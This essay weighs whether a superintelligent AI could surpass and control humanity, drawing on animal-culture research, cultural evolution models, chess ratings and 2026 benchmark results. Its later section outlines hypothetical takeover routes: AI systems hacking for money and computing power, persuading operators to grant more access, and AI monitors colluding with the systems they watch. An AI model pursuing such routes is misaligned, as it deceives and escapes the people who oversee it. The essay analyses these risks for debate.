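Two studies published in March 2024 made a sharp line between human and animal culture harder to defend. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups totalling 66 chimpanzees a puzzle box and everything they needed to open it. None of them opened it in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) got a similar result with a two-step box that bees never opened unaided. A third of the bees paired with a trained demonstrator learned to open it, although the first step brought no reward.

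In both experiments, humans supplied the invention. The animals learned a skill they could not have discovered themselves, but cumulative culture also requires someone to improve the skill and others to adopt the improvement. Chimpanzees are reluctant to adopt improvements. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, most of them kept using a laborious way of opening a box after seeing a better one, and switched only when the old method became much less efficient. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) found that most of the young children tested switched to the better method. Chimpanzees may also be unable to learn some skills. The four in *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* did not learn to make or use the tools from human demonstrations.

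Some evidence suggests that culture accumulates among some wild animals. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* reviews the primatologist Christophe Boesch's argument that chimpanzee techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey and termites have several layers, with local refinements added to methods that many groups share. No one has watched the layers build up, so he infers their history from differences between groups. Humpback whales provide more direct evidence. *What makes human culture unique?* (ASU News, 2024) reports that researchers have found that the whales' songs change, spread between groups and become more complex over time.

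Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude from such evidence that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. They propose that human culture is special because it is *open-ended*, meaning it can keep producing new kinds of things without an obvious limit. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* explains that animal cultures affect a few important activities, such as feeding and courtship, whereas human cultures keep expanding into new ones, from clothing to storytelling. Whale songs, for example, become more complex but remain songs. Open-endedness seems to explain the gap better than the claim that chimpanzees have no cumulative culture, and it helps explain how they could have a modest capacity for culture but almost no power.

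The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still treats the question as unsettled, partly because researchers disagree about what "cumulative" means. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) attribute human achievement to large communities of knowledge, which written language made possible. They think other animals have all the ingredients of human intelligence to some degree, except complex language.

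### Explorers, lost tools and a long delay

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made the best-known case for culture over individual brainpower. One of his examples in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people lived there without difficulty and gave the explorers cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers learned to make their own but left out steps that make the plant safe to live on. Burke and Wills died, probably in part because badly prepared nardoo destroys vitamin B1. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

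Burke and Wills had human brains and much European knowledge, but they lacked what generations of Yandruwandha had learned about one plant, nardoo. This is good evidence that intelligence alone cannot quickly replace inherited knowledge. It does not show that inherited knowledge alone is enough, because a chimpanzee at Cooper Creek would not have learned to make nardoo cakes.

Henrich's second kind of evidence is the loss of technology. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia, its people stopped making several complex tools, although nothing suggests that they had become less intelligent. Henrich offered a mathematical explanation in a 2004 paper. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better by luck or insight. Average skill then changes in each generation by

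−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical learner falls short, β is how much the attempts vary, and N is the number of learners. A large population produces more lucky improvements. If α is eight times β, skill grows only when there are more than about 1,700 learners. For a harder skill, with α at nine times β, the threshold rises to about 4,500. Below the threshold, people gradually lose the skill. The model is simple and the Tasmanian record is open to other explanations, but it shows how two populations with identical brains could end up with very different technology.

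Chapman's point about timing supports Henrich. Technologies that made humans much more powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, he writes (in the passage quoted on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*), apparently because of cultural evolution rather than any rise in innate intelligence. He says the same of the enormous growth in power since the industrial revolution. Another commenter notes that our species appeared about 200,000 years ago, farming about 12,000 years ago and writing perhaps 5,000 years ago. If a better brain were enough for dominance, we would expect humans to have become dominant much sooner.

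Chapman goes too far in saying that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for most of this time. Long before farming, people cooked their food, hunted the largest land animals and settled in Australia and the Arctic, while chimpanzees stayed in Africa. But he is right that brains changed little while human power grew a thousandfold. Bostrom's comparison of Kanzi with Witten obscures this, because Witten also had some 2,500 years of mathematics to draw on and would not have worked on string theory if he had been born with the same brain 50,000 years ago.

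The critique of the chimpanzee analogy is that if humans overtook chimpanzees by pooling the discoveries of millions of people over thousands of years, the comparison gives no reason to expect a single, cleverer mind to overtake humanity. Such a mind might be more like Wills at Cooper Creek, who was very able but lacked the particular knowledge he needed.

### Culture depends on minds

Supporters of the analogy can reply that the capacity for culture is itself a product of the brain. Kanzi lived among humans and had teachers, yet he learned only a few hundred symbols. The chimpanzees in the puzzle-box experiment could watch a trained companion but mostly failed to copy her. In both cases the animals had access to knowledge but could make little use of it.

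Intelligence and culture may also strengthen each other. *The evolution of animal 'cultures' and social intelligence* (2007) finds support among great apes for both the claim that "you need to be smart to sustain culture" and the claim that "culture makes you smart". *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) found that, among zoo animals, the more sociable Sumatran orangutans solved problems better than Bornean ones. One explanation is that when a species evolves to learn better from others, its members also become better at solving problems on their own. If so, it would be misleading to draw a clean line between social skill and general intelligence.

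Morgan and Feldman's proposal may also support this reply. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that open-ended culture could depend on demanding abilities such as inventing new goals, combining ideas and reasoning by analogy. Most definitions of intelligence, including the one that supporters of the argument use, cover these abilities.

It is still uncertain how much culture depends on individual understanding. People can improve a technique by copying whoever gets the best results, even if nobody knows why it works. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* raises the possibility that culture accumulates through repeated copying alone, without any special cognitive capacity. Copying cannot be the whole explanation for humans, since many animals copy one another and none has built up anything like human technology. But the role of copying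 is a reason to doubt that each gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in culture.

On this reply, intelligence is therefore still a cause of human power, but the simple version of the analogy fails. Humans needed brains that could learn from others and sometimes improve what they learned, but those brains gave them great power only in large, connected populations and after a very long time.

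### What AI systems would inherit

AI systems would not have to repeat that long history. Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, so a new model starts with knowledge that took humanity thousands of years to collect. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that the same training code and computing power might have achieved very little in 1950, when there was no internet to learn from. This supports Henrich's view of where ability comes from. It also makes Chapman's timing objection much less reassuring, because the slow accumulation of knowledge has already happened.

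Humanity already has its own written record, so AI would gain an advantage from that record only by using it better. A single system can draw on medicine, chemistry and law at once, whereas a human expert usually knows one field well. But much practical knowledge is missing from the record. The explorers Burke and Wills could not have learned from any European book how to prepare nardoo, an Australian fern, and many laboratory and factory techniques still pass from person to person. An AI system would have to get such knowledge from people or rediscover it through experiments, some of which it could not run any faster than people can.

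Copying is a clearer advantage for AI. Raising and training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, as another commenter notes, while an AI system could copy itself in seconds or minutes. In Henrich's model, exact copying brings α close to zero, so skills no longer decay as they pass from one learner to the next. But progress in the model also depends on variation between attempts, so a million identical copies that all tried the same thing would contribute no more than one. To resemble a large population of inventors, the copies would need different experiences and a way to combine what they had learned.

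Today's AI systems can exchange messages and read one another's work, but what one copy learns in a conversation does not automatically pass to the others. Nothing in the evidence about human culture suggests that this barrier is permanent, and AI companies have strong reasons to remove it. If they do, a large group of AI agents could accumulate knowledge much faster than people can, even if no single agent was far more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

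The dominance argument survives if its premise changes from "humans are more intelligent" to something like "humans are better at acquiring, improving and jointly using knowledge". The danger then comes from many AI agents that are better at this than we are, or from one system that can do the work of many. A single brilliant system working in isolation is a much weaker threat on this account. The contest would also differ from the one between humans and chimpanzees, because human civilisation has a vast store of knowledge, and the machines would at first depend on us for electricity, chips and repairs.

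The role of culture weakens the leverage argument more. The tripling of the brain eventually had enormous consequences, so it would be unwise to assume that changes in a mind have effects in proportion to their size. But those consequences came through culture, and most arrived long after the brain had stopped growing. If the step into open-ended culture can happen only once, as Vinding believes, further gains in intelligence may have less dramatic effects. The gains could still be very large if machines can learn from one another much better than humans do, but the evidence for that would have to come from AI systems themselves.

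## Whether a mind could surpass humans as humans surpass chimpanzees

A chimpanzee could attend physics lectures all its life without learning any physics. Many supporters of the analogy expect a similar gap to open between humans and superhuman machines, while critics such as Vinding think such a gap can open only once.

Whether a mind could surpass humans as humans surpass chimpanzees depends largely on whether the comparison is about understanding or speed. People can probably grasp any general idea that a machine could explain to them, given enough time and help, so a superintelligence need not be as hard for us to understand as we are for chimpanzees. But it might still do in a week what would take people a century, and nothing known about brains or computers rules this out.

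### Steps from zero to one

Vinding describes two steps that he thinks no future mind can repeat. One is symbolic language, which lets people represent complex ideas and so build sciences. Chimpanzees have no physics, while humans can predict the motion of the planets very accurately. A superintelligence could improve those predictions slightly, but it could not repeat the step from no physics to physics, because humans have already taken it. He makes much the same point about biology, where he thinks later refinements can hardly match the discovery of natural selection.

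The other step is technology that each generation improves. Other animals get their energy from food, whereas humans harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. Humans also store much of their knowledge in books and on hard disks. A more intelligent species could harvest more energy and store more knowledge, but Vinding calls such gains "merely quantitative". Like Chapman, he stresses that both steps took thousands of years of cultural change.

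He is probably right about the planets, since there is little accuracy left to gain. His argument is weaker for subjects where current theories work badly. Nobody knows how to stop ageing, for example, and a mind that worked it out might change human life more than Newton did.

Quantitative gains can also be very large. People use about 25 times as much energy as their bodies burn, which is the entire gain from digestion to power stations. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries nearly 9,000 times as much energy as people use. A species that captured a tenth of it would be much further ahead of us in energy use than we are ahead of an animal that lives on its food alone.

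Humans still lack some abilities entirely. We cannot copy a trained mind or edit its memories directly, but engineers can already copy a trained AI model in minutes. It is partly a matter of definition whether this is a new kind of ability or just a faster way of educating people. That ambiguity weakens any argument that relies on sorting differences into two kinds.

### Understanding a more capable mind

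Vinding quotes two other writers who reject the claim that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible. One is the economist Robin Hanson, who was responding to a suggestion that we would understand future machines no better than goldfish understand us. Hanson replied that goldfish do not understand us mainly because they seem unable to understand anything abstractly. He argued that people can think abstractly and already have several sciences of the mind, so they can understand a good deal about minds much more capable than their own.

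The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam considers an extreme case, a computer that surrounds a star and uses all its energy. Humans can work out some facts about such a computer, while no chimpanzee could say anything comparable about a human city. Physics limits how much computing it could do in the star's lifetime. If several such computers surrounded different stars, the speed of light would set a minimum delay on messages between them. Game theory and evolutionary theory suggest that programs inside each one would compete for its finite resources.

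Hanson and Naam make a good case that we could know general facts about a superintelligence, but such facts would be less helpful for predicting what it would do next. An economist who has never been to Tokyo can explain why the city has a stock exchange, but she can't predict tomorrow's share prices. Someone trying to stop a hostile plan needs to know what the plan is, and knowing that a superintelligence can't exceed the speed of light rules out very few plans.

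David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, goes further. He thinks that no mind could have ideas that humans are inherently unable to comprehend. He gave his reasons in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, and they amount to this:

1. A human brain can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. People can increase both, because they could use whatever technology makes another mind faster to speed up their own thinking.
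3. If some idea required a special piece of hardware, that hardware would itself be a kind of computer, and people could add a device to their brains that did the same job.

Deutsch argues against the astronomer Martin Rees, who believes extraterrestrials might understand something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes.

Patel doubted that anyone could easily expand human memory and speed. He also said that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans fall into the lowest level of a national literacy survey and so struggle to total a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that they could if they acquired the right background and wanted to. He said that because so many people have this difficulty, its cause must be "software", meaning what they have learned and what they care about. He gave the example of relatives who had to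 emigrate and soon spoke languages they had never wanted to learn.

Patel then cited identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores he said correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that adoptive parents might unconsciously respond in similar ways to some trait the twins share. This is possible, but he could not say what the trait was. If inherited brain differences do affect what people can understand, a brain better than any human's might understand still more. Deutsch could still say that such differences affect only how quickly people learn, and the twin studies would not refute him.

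His argument also gives people who find it reassuring a reason to worry. Deutsch told Patel that we could probably program an ape with a full human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons. If he is right, apes already have hardware that is nearly good enough but lack the program, and the hardware has not protected them from us. Deutsch thinks that humans already have the program and that no better kind is possible, but this part of his view has the least evidence behind it. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* concludes that at least his hope that science will keep making the world more comprehensible is delusional.

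### Understanding it in time

The principle behind Deutsch's first step assumes unlimited time and memory. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, points out that no real computer has either, and that in the real world time is often a matter of life and death. He makes this point against people who expect to run humanlike minds on silicon, but it also makes Deutsch's argument less reassuring, because people can't use an explanation they need today if it would take them thirty years to understand.

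Suppose a machine produced a mathematical proof ten million lines long. At ten seconds a line, a mathematician who worked 2,000 hours a year would need almost 14 years to read it once. If a computer could check every line, mathematicians could know that the proof was correct without yet fully understanding why. They would probably not have to read all of it, since a long proof often rests on a few ideas that people can learn separately, so such a proof would not be evidence of a truth beyond human comprehension. But a theorem doesn't change while people study it, whereas if the ten million lines were instructions for an attack already under way, an explanation three years later would come too late.

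Deutsch answers that people could speed up their own thinking with the same technology. That would require devices that nobody has built, and surgeons would have to connect them to living brains. Engineers can put faster chips into a data centre without surgery, so machines would very probably benefit first. Until people caught up, they would have to rely on machines to explain other machines, which would help only if the explanations were honest.

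### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a mind could be superintelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of his book, summarises them:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on tasks that they can divide among themselves.
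- A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, even if it is no better at the tasks they can do.

Only a quality superintelligence would surpass us in quite the way we surpass chimpanzees, and Vinding and Deutsch give reasons to doubt that one could exist. But Bostrom thinks any of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually create the others. A group of very fast minds could spend the equivalent of centuries looking for a better design, and would find one if it exists. Even if it doesn't, people would still have to deal with the very fast minds.

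One argument that machines could surpass human minds is that their hardware is faster. According to Shortform's summary of Bostrom's figures, a neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second. The reading-group guide gives his estimate that computer components are ten million times faster than neurons, or about two billion cycles a second, which is an ordinary speed for a processor. Electronic signals can approach the speed of light, 300 million metres a second, so they can travel up to 2.5 million times faster than nerve signals. In the time a nerve signal takes to cross 15 centimetres of brain, a little over a thousandth of a second, light travels 375 kilometres. A computer much larger than a skull could therefore still send signals between its parts faster than a brain can send them from one side to the other.

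These ratios do not mean that a machine would think ten million times faster than a person. A neuron does much more in one cycle than a transistor does, and billions of neurons work at once. Nobody knows how much computing it takes to do what a brain does, or therefore how to convert the speed of a component into the speed of a mind. But the ratios are so large that a machine could lose most of the advantage and still think much faster than a person. A machine that thought only a thousand times faster would do a year's worth of human thinking in under nine hours.

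Kelly objects to this too. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism." He argues that biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, he says, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out, and someone must check them against the real thing. This is a strong objection to the idea that a superintelligence could cure cancer in an afternoon. It is much weaker in mathematics and software, where the experiments are computations. A machine could also use its extra thinking time to choose better experiments.

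Adding more minds may help less than making each one faster. In the guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, a person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would be only a little quicker than one. One commenter on the guide says he measured scientific progress using four lists of significant advances and found that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000. On his figures, the total number of advances hardly depended on how many scientists there were. He had not published the analysis, so it deserves caution, but if it is even roughly right, a million extra AI researchers might achieve surprisingly little.

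How much the decline would limit a superintelligence depends on its cause. The commenter blames organisation, because no scientist can read more than a tiny share of what the others write. AI systems that could share memories would largely escape that problem. Others in the discussion think earlier scientists made the easy discoveries. A researcher who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the first experiments needed little more than a flake of the material with a few wires attached. Within a few years, a publishable experiment meant stacking several perfect sheets with wires in exact positions. If discoveries keep getting harder in this way, a superintelligence would face the same rising difficulty, though it would start with more ability to handle it.

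### From an ordinary person to Einstein

Some supporters think human intelligence covers such a small range that machines will pass through it quickly and continue far beyond. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein crowded near the left end. The last two are almost touching, because their brains have the same parts and differ at most by what he calls "engine tweaks". He adds that humans evolved to hunt deer and argue over the meat, so it would be surprising if their brains were close to the best possible design for physics. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and said Einstein should be "way off on the right".

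Yudkowsky and Hofstadter may have been measuring different things, since Yudkowsky's line shows distance between brain designs and Hofstadter seems to have had achievements in mind. A small difference in design can make a large difference in achievement, as Bostrom argued when he compared the bonobo Kanzi with the physicist Edward Witten. Supporters who accept that argument cannot also assume that the small difference in design between an ordinary person and Einstein makes only a small difference in ability. Yudkowsky also admits that he took his picture of the far right of the line from science fiction, and that fiction is not evidence.

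Vinding tests the diagram on chess, where ratings measure skill. If a player's rating is *d* points below an opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible player would have a rating of about 3,600. A deficit of 700 points gives an expected score of about 1.7 per cent, which is three or four draws in a hundred games and no wins. The table uses the exact differences and takes 2,100 as a typical rating for an expert.

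| Weaker player | Stronger player | Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsen (2,882) | Best possible player (3,600, assumed) | 718 | 1.6% |
| Expert (2,100) | Carlsen | 782 | 1.1% |
| Novice (800) | Carlsen | 2,082 | 0.0006% |
| Beginner (300) | Carlsen | 2,582 | 0.00004% |

On these figures, Carlsen is about as far below perfection as an expert is below Carlsen, and the gap between a beginner and Carlsen is more than three times as wide as the gap between Carlsen and perfection. From Yudkowsky's diagram, one would expect the gap above Carlsen to be the wider one. Vinding adds that computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating a novice in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

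The assumed ceiling of 3,600 looks too low. The Computer Chess Rating Lists, a volunteer project that plays chess programs against one another, rate recent versions of Stockfish above 3,600, and new versions still beat old ones. These ratings come from games between programs, so they are not strictly comparable with Carlsen's, which he earned against people. Even so, 3,600 is unlikely to be the ceiling if a program with that rating is still improving.

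Chess probably ends in a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, which limits how far anyone's rating can exceed a good player's. Suppose Carlsen drew one game in five against a perfect opponent and lost the rest. His expected score would be 10 per cent, so under the Elo formula the perfect player would be rated only 382 points above him, however much more it understood about the game. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw every game against a superintelligence.

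Designing a vaccine or a computer chip has no equivalent of a draw. One design can be ten times better than another, and a third ten times better again, until physics sets a limit. Vinding himself says that chess by no means reflects all relevant tasks. His evidence about the four decades is better than his evidence about the ceiling because the draw does not affect it, and it suggests that human ability can vary widely. The room for improvement beyond human ability could still be much larger in other fields than in chess. Even on his own figures, the best human player in history would almost never take a point from the machine.

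### More than one scale

Yudkowsky's line and the chess ratings both arrange minds in a single order, which Kelly thinks is a mistake. If there were a single scale, he argues, we should be able to rank an octopus, a parrot and a horse by intelligence, but no scientific evidence supports any one order. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is poor at most of what we value. He expects AI systems, too, to be brilliant in some respects and weak in others, because engineers always have to trade one strength for another.

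Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make this objection more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them. If one formula gave a system an overall intelligence of 3.56, another about as plausible would give a very different figure. They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to have "strange" intelligence, which combines superhuman ability with errors that few people would make. In *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly considers it a fallacy to describe intelligence "purely", without regard to a particular agent's limits, strategies and goals.

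Kelly's claim about trade-offs would do the most to rule out a superintelligence if it were true, but it is also his weakest. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and others, argues that the trade-offs constraining human cognition do not limit artificial minds. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a data centre can use millions of times as much power. Engineers with a fixed budget must choose between strengths, but with a much larger budget they can often improve all of them. A modern phone, for instance, is a better calculator, map and camera than most of the separate devices people carried forty years ago.

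The objection to a single scale is sound, but we can still compare two particular minds. If one person is better than another at every school subject, we can rank them without deciding how much each subject counts. Humans do not beat chimpanzees at everything, but the exceptions have not helped chimpanzees. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do undermine the habit of inferring broad ability from a single test, and they warn sceptics against this as much as enthusiasts. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a poodle has a blind spot, but so do people who fall for optical illusions.

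Results from 2026 fit their description well. FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch introduced its hardest tier in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer distinguish the best systems. Most professional mathematicians could not solve most of these problems. The rise took fourteen months, while computers needed four decades in chess. However, FrontierMath starts at research level, so it covers only the top of the human range.

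ARC-AGI-3 is close to the opposite kind of test. It consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The best system scored about 0.5 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. On 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair one for comparing models.

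The choice of score is less obvious when comparing Astra with people. Deutsch's argument for human universality counts the notebooks and computers that people use to extend their memory, and by that standard a model should be allowed its harness too. The higher score would then mean that Astra has nearly caught up with people on these games. But people don't need a company to design a memory for them before they play an unfamiliar game, so the lower score may better measure what the model can do by itself. Either way, a system that could solve almost any problem on a research mathematics test had trouble, under ordinary conditions, with games that people solve without instructions.

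This unevenness could make a dangerous system harder to recognise. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard. A system could be far better than any human at research and engineering and still make mistakes a child would avoid, which might persuade people that it was harmless.

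## Whether greater intelligence would bring control

A machine could be far better than any person at science, engineering and planning but have no money, legal rights or hands. It would run on a company's computers, and its owner could switch it off. According to premise 2, machines like this could still gain control of the future and decide, instead of people, what happens to humanity.

Intelligence alone would probably not be enough to gain control, because even a brilliant mind can do little without tools, information and allies. People hold nearly all of these today, but they are already giving AI systems access to them, and a large number of fast systems could do far more with that access than any human genius. The objections to premise 2 are good reasons to doubt that a takeover would be quick or certain, but they do not show that it is impossible.

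### Routes to power

Grace (2022) separates fast routes to control from gradual ones in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a post for the research group AI Impacts that lists gaps in the case for existential risk. On a fast route, AI systems invent something overwhelmingly powerful or out-plan everyone, perhaps after improving themselves in an intelligence explosion. On a gradual route, they are better than people at acquiring money and influence, and over many years they gain so much that people have too little left to resist them.

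Technology is the most direct route from greater intelligence to control. A small group with a weapon or manufacturing method that nobody else understands can control a much larger group. Machines that did a century of research in a few years might have many such inventions, and would not have to disclose them.

Better planning could bring power even without new inventions. A system that forecast markets slightly better than its rivals could make money, then pay people to do physical work for it. A system good at breaking into computers could steal money, secrets and computing power.

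A third route is persuasion. A system might talk its operators into giving it more access, or convince officials to trust it. Grace imagines AI systems that cannot vote or own property but speak so movingly about being an oppressed minority that people are tempted to hand them power.

All of these routes are easier for many copies than for one. Ten thousand copies that each worked ten times as fast as a person would do the work of 100,000 people, even if they worked only normal hours. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* imagines being awake for only one day a month while everyone else lives normally. He thinks the changes would completely overwhelm him after a few such days. People could be in that position if fast AI systems did much of the world's work, though he accepts that a few fast systems in an otherwise slow world would not have this effect.

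### One system or many

In the paperclip story, a single machine takes over. To do this, it would need what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that neither governments nor other AI systems could stop it. Such a lead is less likely if several companies are only months apart.

Control could also pass to many systems without any one of them being far ahead. Suppose a company lets an AI system run its purchasing, and its competitors do the same to keep up. Ministries start to rely on similar systems to draft regulations, and armies to plan logistics. At first, people could reverse each of these decisions. Years later, the systems together might run so much of the economy and the state that nobody could take the work back without causing a disaster.

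Rivalry among AI systems would not necessarily protect us. The European empires fought one another for centuries while taking control of other continents. Their rivalry did sometimes help the people they threatened, who could play one empire off against another. Humans might likewise use some AI systems to watch the rest, but this could fail if the watchers preferred a deal with the systems they were watching to protecting our interests.

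### Clever individuals and powerful societies

Grace thinks the usual argument confuses what one human can do with what a human society can do. She compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the world because of what society has built.

Grace concludes that a machine somewhat more intelligent than a person should not be expected to outdo whole institutions. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She allows an exception for fields in which success depends on the few most capable people. If no living person can solve a mathematical problem, humanity as a whole cannot solve it, so the first machine to do so surpasses everyone at once. Weapons programmes usually differ because they need a great deal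 of ordinary work as well as a few brilliant ideas.

The objection is convincing against a lone machine slightly cleverer than we are, but much less so against the ten thousand fast copies, whose combined labour would match that of the Manhattan Project's workforce. Grace herself says that the total amount of AI thinking matters. She doubts that AI systems could take over if all of them together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but thinks they probably could if together they were as capable as a million present-day civilisations. She also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with one another.

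Grace also argues that most people gain influence by selling their labour, but an AI system's earnings would go to its owner, which makes it harder for AI to grow rich legally. However, owners don't always control what they own. A child king may own the whole country while a regent makes every decision. If a company's staff no longer understood its operations, its owners could end up in much the same position.

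Grace also makes Chollet's point that the cleverest people do not take over the world. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. She knows of no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh an opponent's advantage in money, allies and social standing. She is right that nobody has shown that it must. But a person with an IQ of 130 has only one body and about sixteen waking hours a day, so the comparison is weak evidence about an opponent that can copy itself.

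Corporations are a better test, because a large one can do things that no individual can. They seek power and pursue goals that differ from most people's, yet Grace points out that we don't usually regard them as a threat to human existence. The obvious reply is that a corporation consists of people, who can refuse an order, call the police or resign. Grace anticipates this and says the argument for AI risk then has to rely on that difference explicitly. It can, because a company staffed entirely by AI agents would have no human employees to refuse. Experience with ordinary corporations is therefore reassuring only while AI systems still need many human helpers.

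### Survival and power

Another objection is that intelligence may not help a species much in the long run. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, measures success by how long a group of organisms lasts. Our species is about 300,000 years old. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years and single-celled cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion.

Klotz also looks at mass extinctions. When an asteroid killed the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago, the animals that survived tended to be small, eat many kinds of food and shelter in burrows or water. Researchers who study that extinction do not list intelligence among the traits that helped them survive. Klotz cites a 2016 finding that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. He also says humans are the only species to have created threats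 to their own existence, such as nuclear weapons, and he thinks this danger comes with general intelligence.

The comparison of lifespans is uneven because horseshoe crabs are a group of related species and *Homo sapiens* is one species. Klotz acknowledges that 300,000 years is too short to show that intelligence is harmful in the long run, and claims only that its long-term value is unproven.

Even if Klotz is right, his argument is about how long a species lasts, not how much power it has over others while it exists. Horseshoe crabs have survived for 450 million years, but they cannot stop drug companies from catching them and draining some of their blood to test medicines for contamination. Klotz accepts that humans are ecologically dominant and that intelligence gives extraordinary instrumental power, which is all that premise 2 needs. A superintelligence that took control and destroyed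 itself a century later would still have had time to destroy us. Klotz's argument also adds a worry, because he expects even an AI system with good goals to create new existential dangers.

### Experiments, data and other bottlenecks

As Kelly argued, thinking faster does not make experiments faster. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the game-playing program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road until the existing ones drove better. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever learning requires experiments on people or organisations, as with new drugs and economic policies.

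The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive with very little practice, as LeCun also observed. The long delay therefore comes from how much data today's AI needs, and nothing suggests that this need is fixed. This reply works well for driving but less well for drug trials, in which researchers have to wait to see whether patients recover, however quickly they learn from each result.

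Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. Grace thinks forks, for example, are already about 95 per cent as good as they can be. Weather far ahead may be too chaotic for any mind to forecast. But she expects much more room for improvement in contests, where a competitor only needs to be better than the other side. A struggle for control is a contest, so a superintelligence could win it while being far from perfect. But its opponents could adapt, as people do when they learn to ignore new kinds of advertising.

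Widespread use of AI does not guarantee large effects either. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by the AI Futures Project, cite a study which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours and raised labour productivity by less than one percentage point.

The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get a set of tariff rates from a chatbot in a single session. It also expects the hours to rise quickly. The study looked at people who occasionally consulted much less capable systems, so it is weak evidence about machines that could act unprompted.

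### The advantages people already have

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that the argument is about intelligence when it should be about power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. Like Chapman, they attribute the growth of human power to technology, not to better brains. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but deny that people must let capable systems become powerful.

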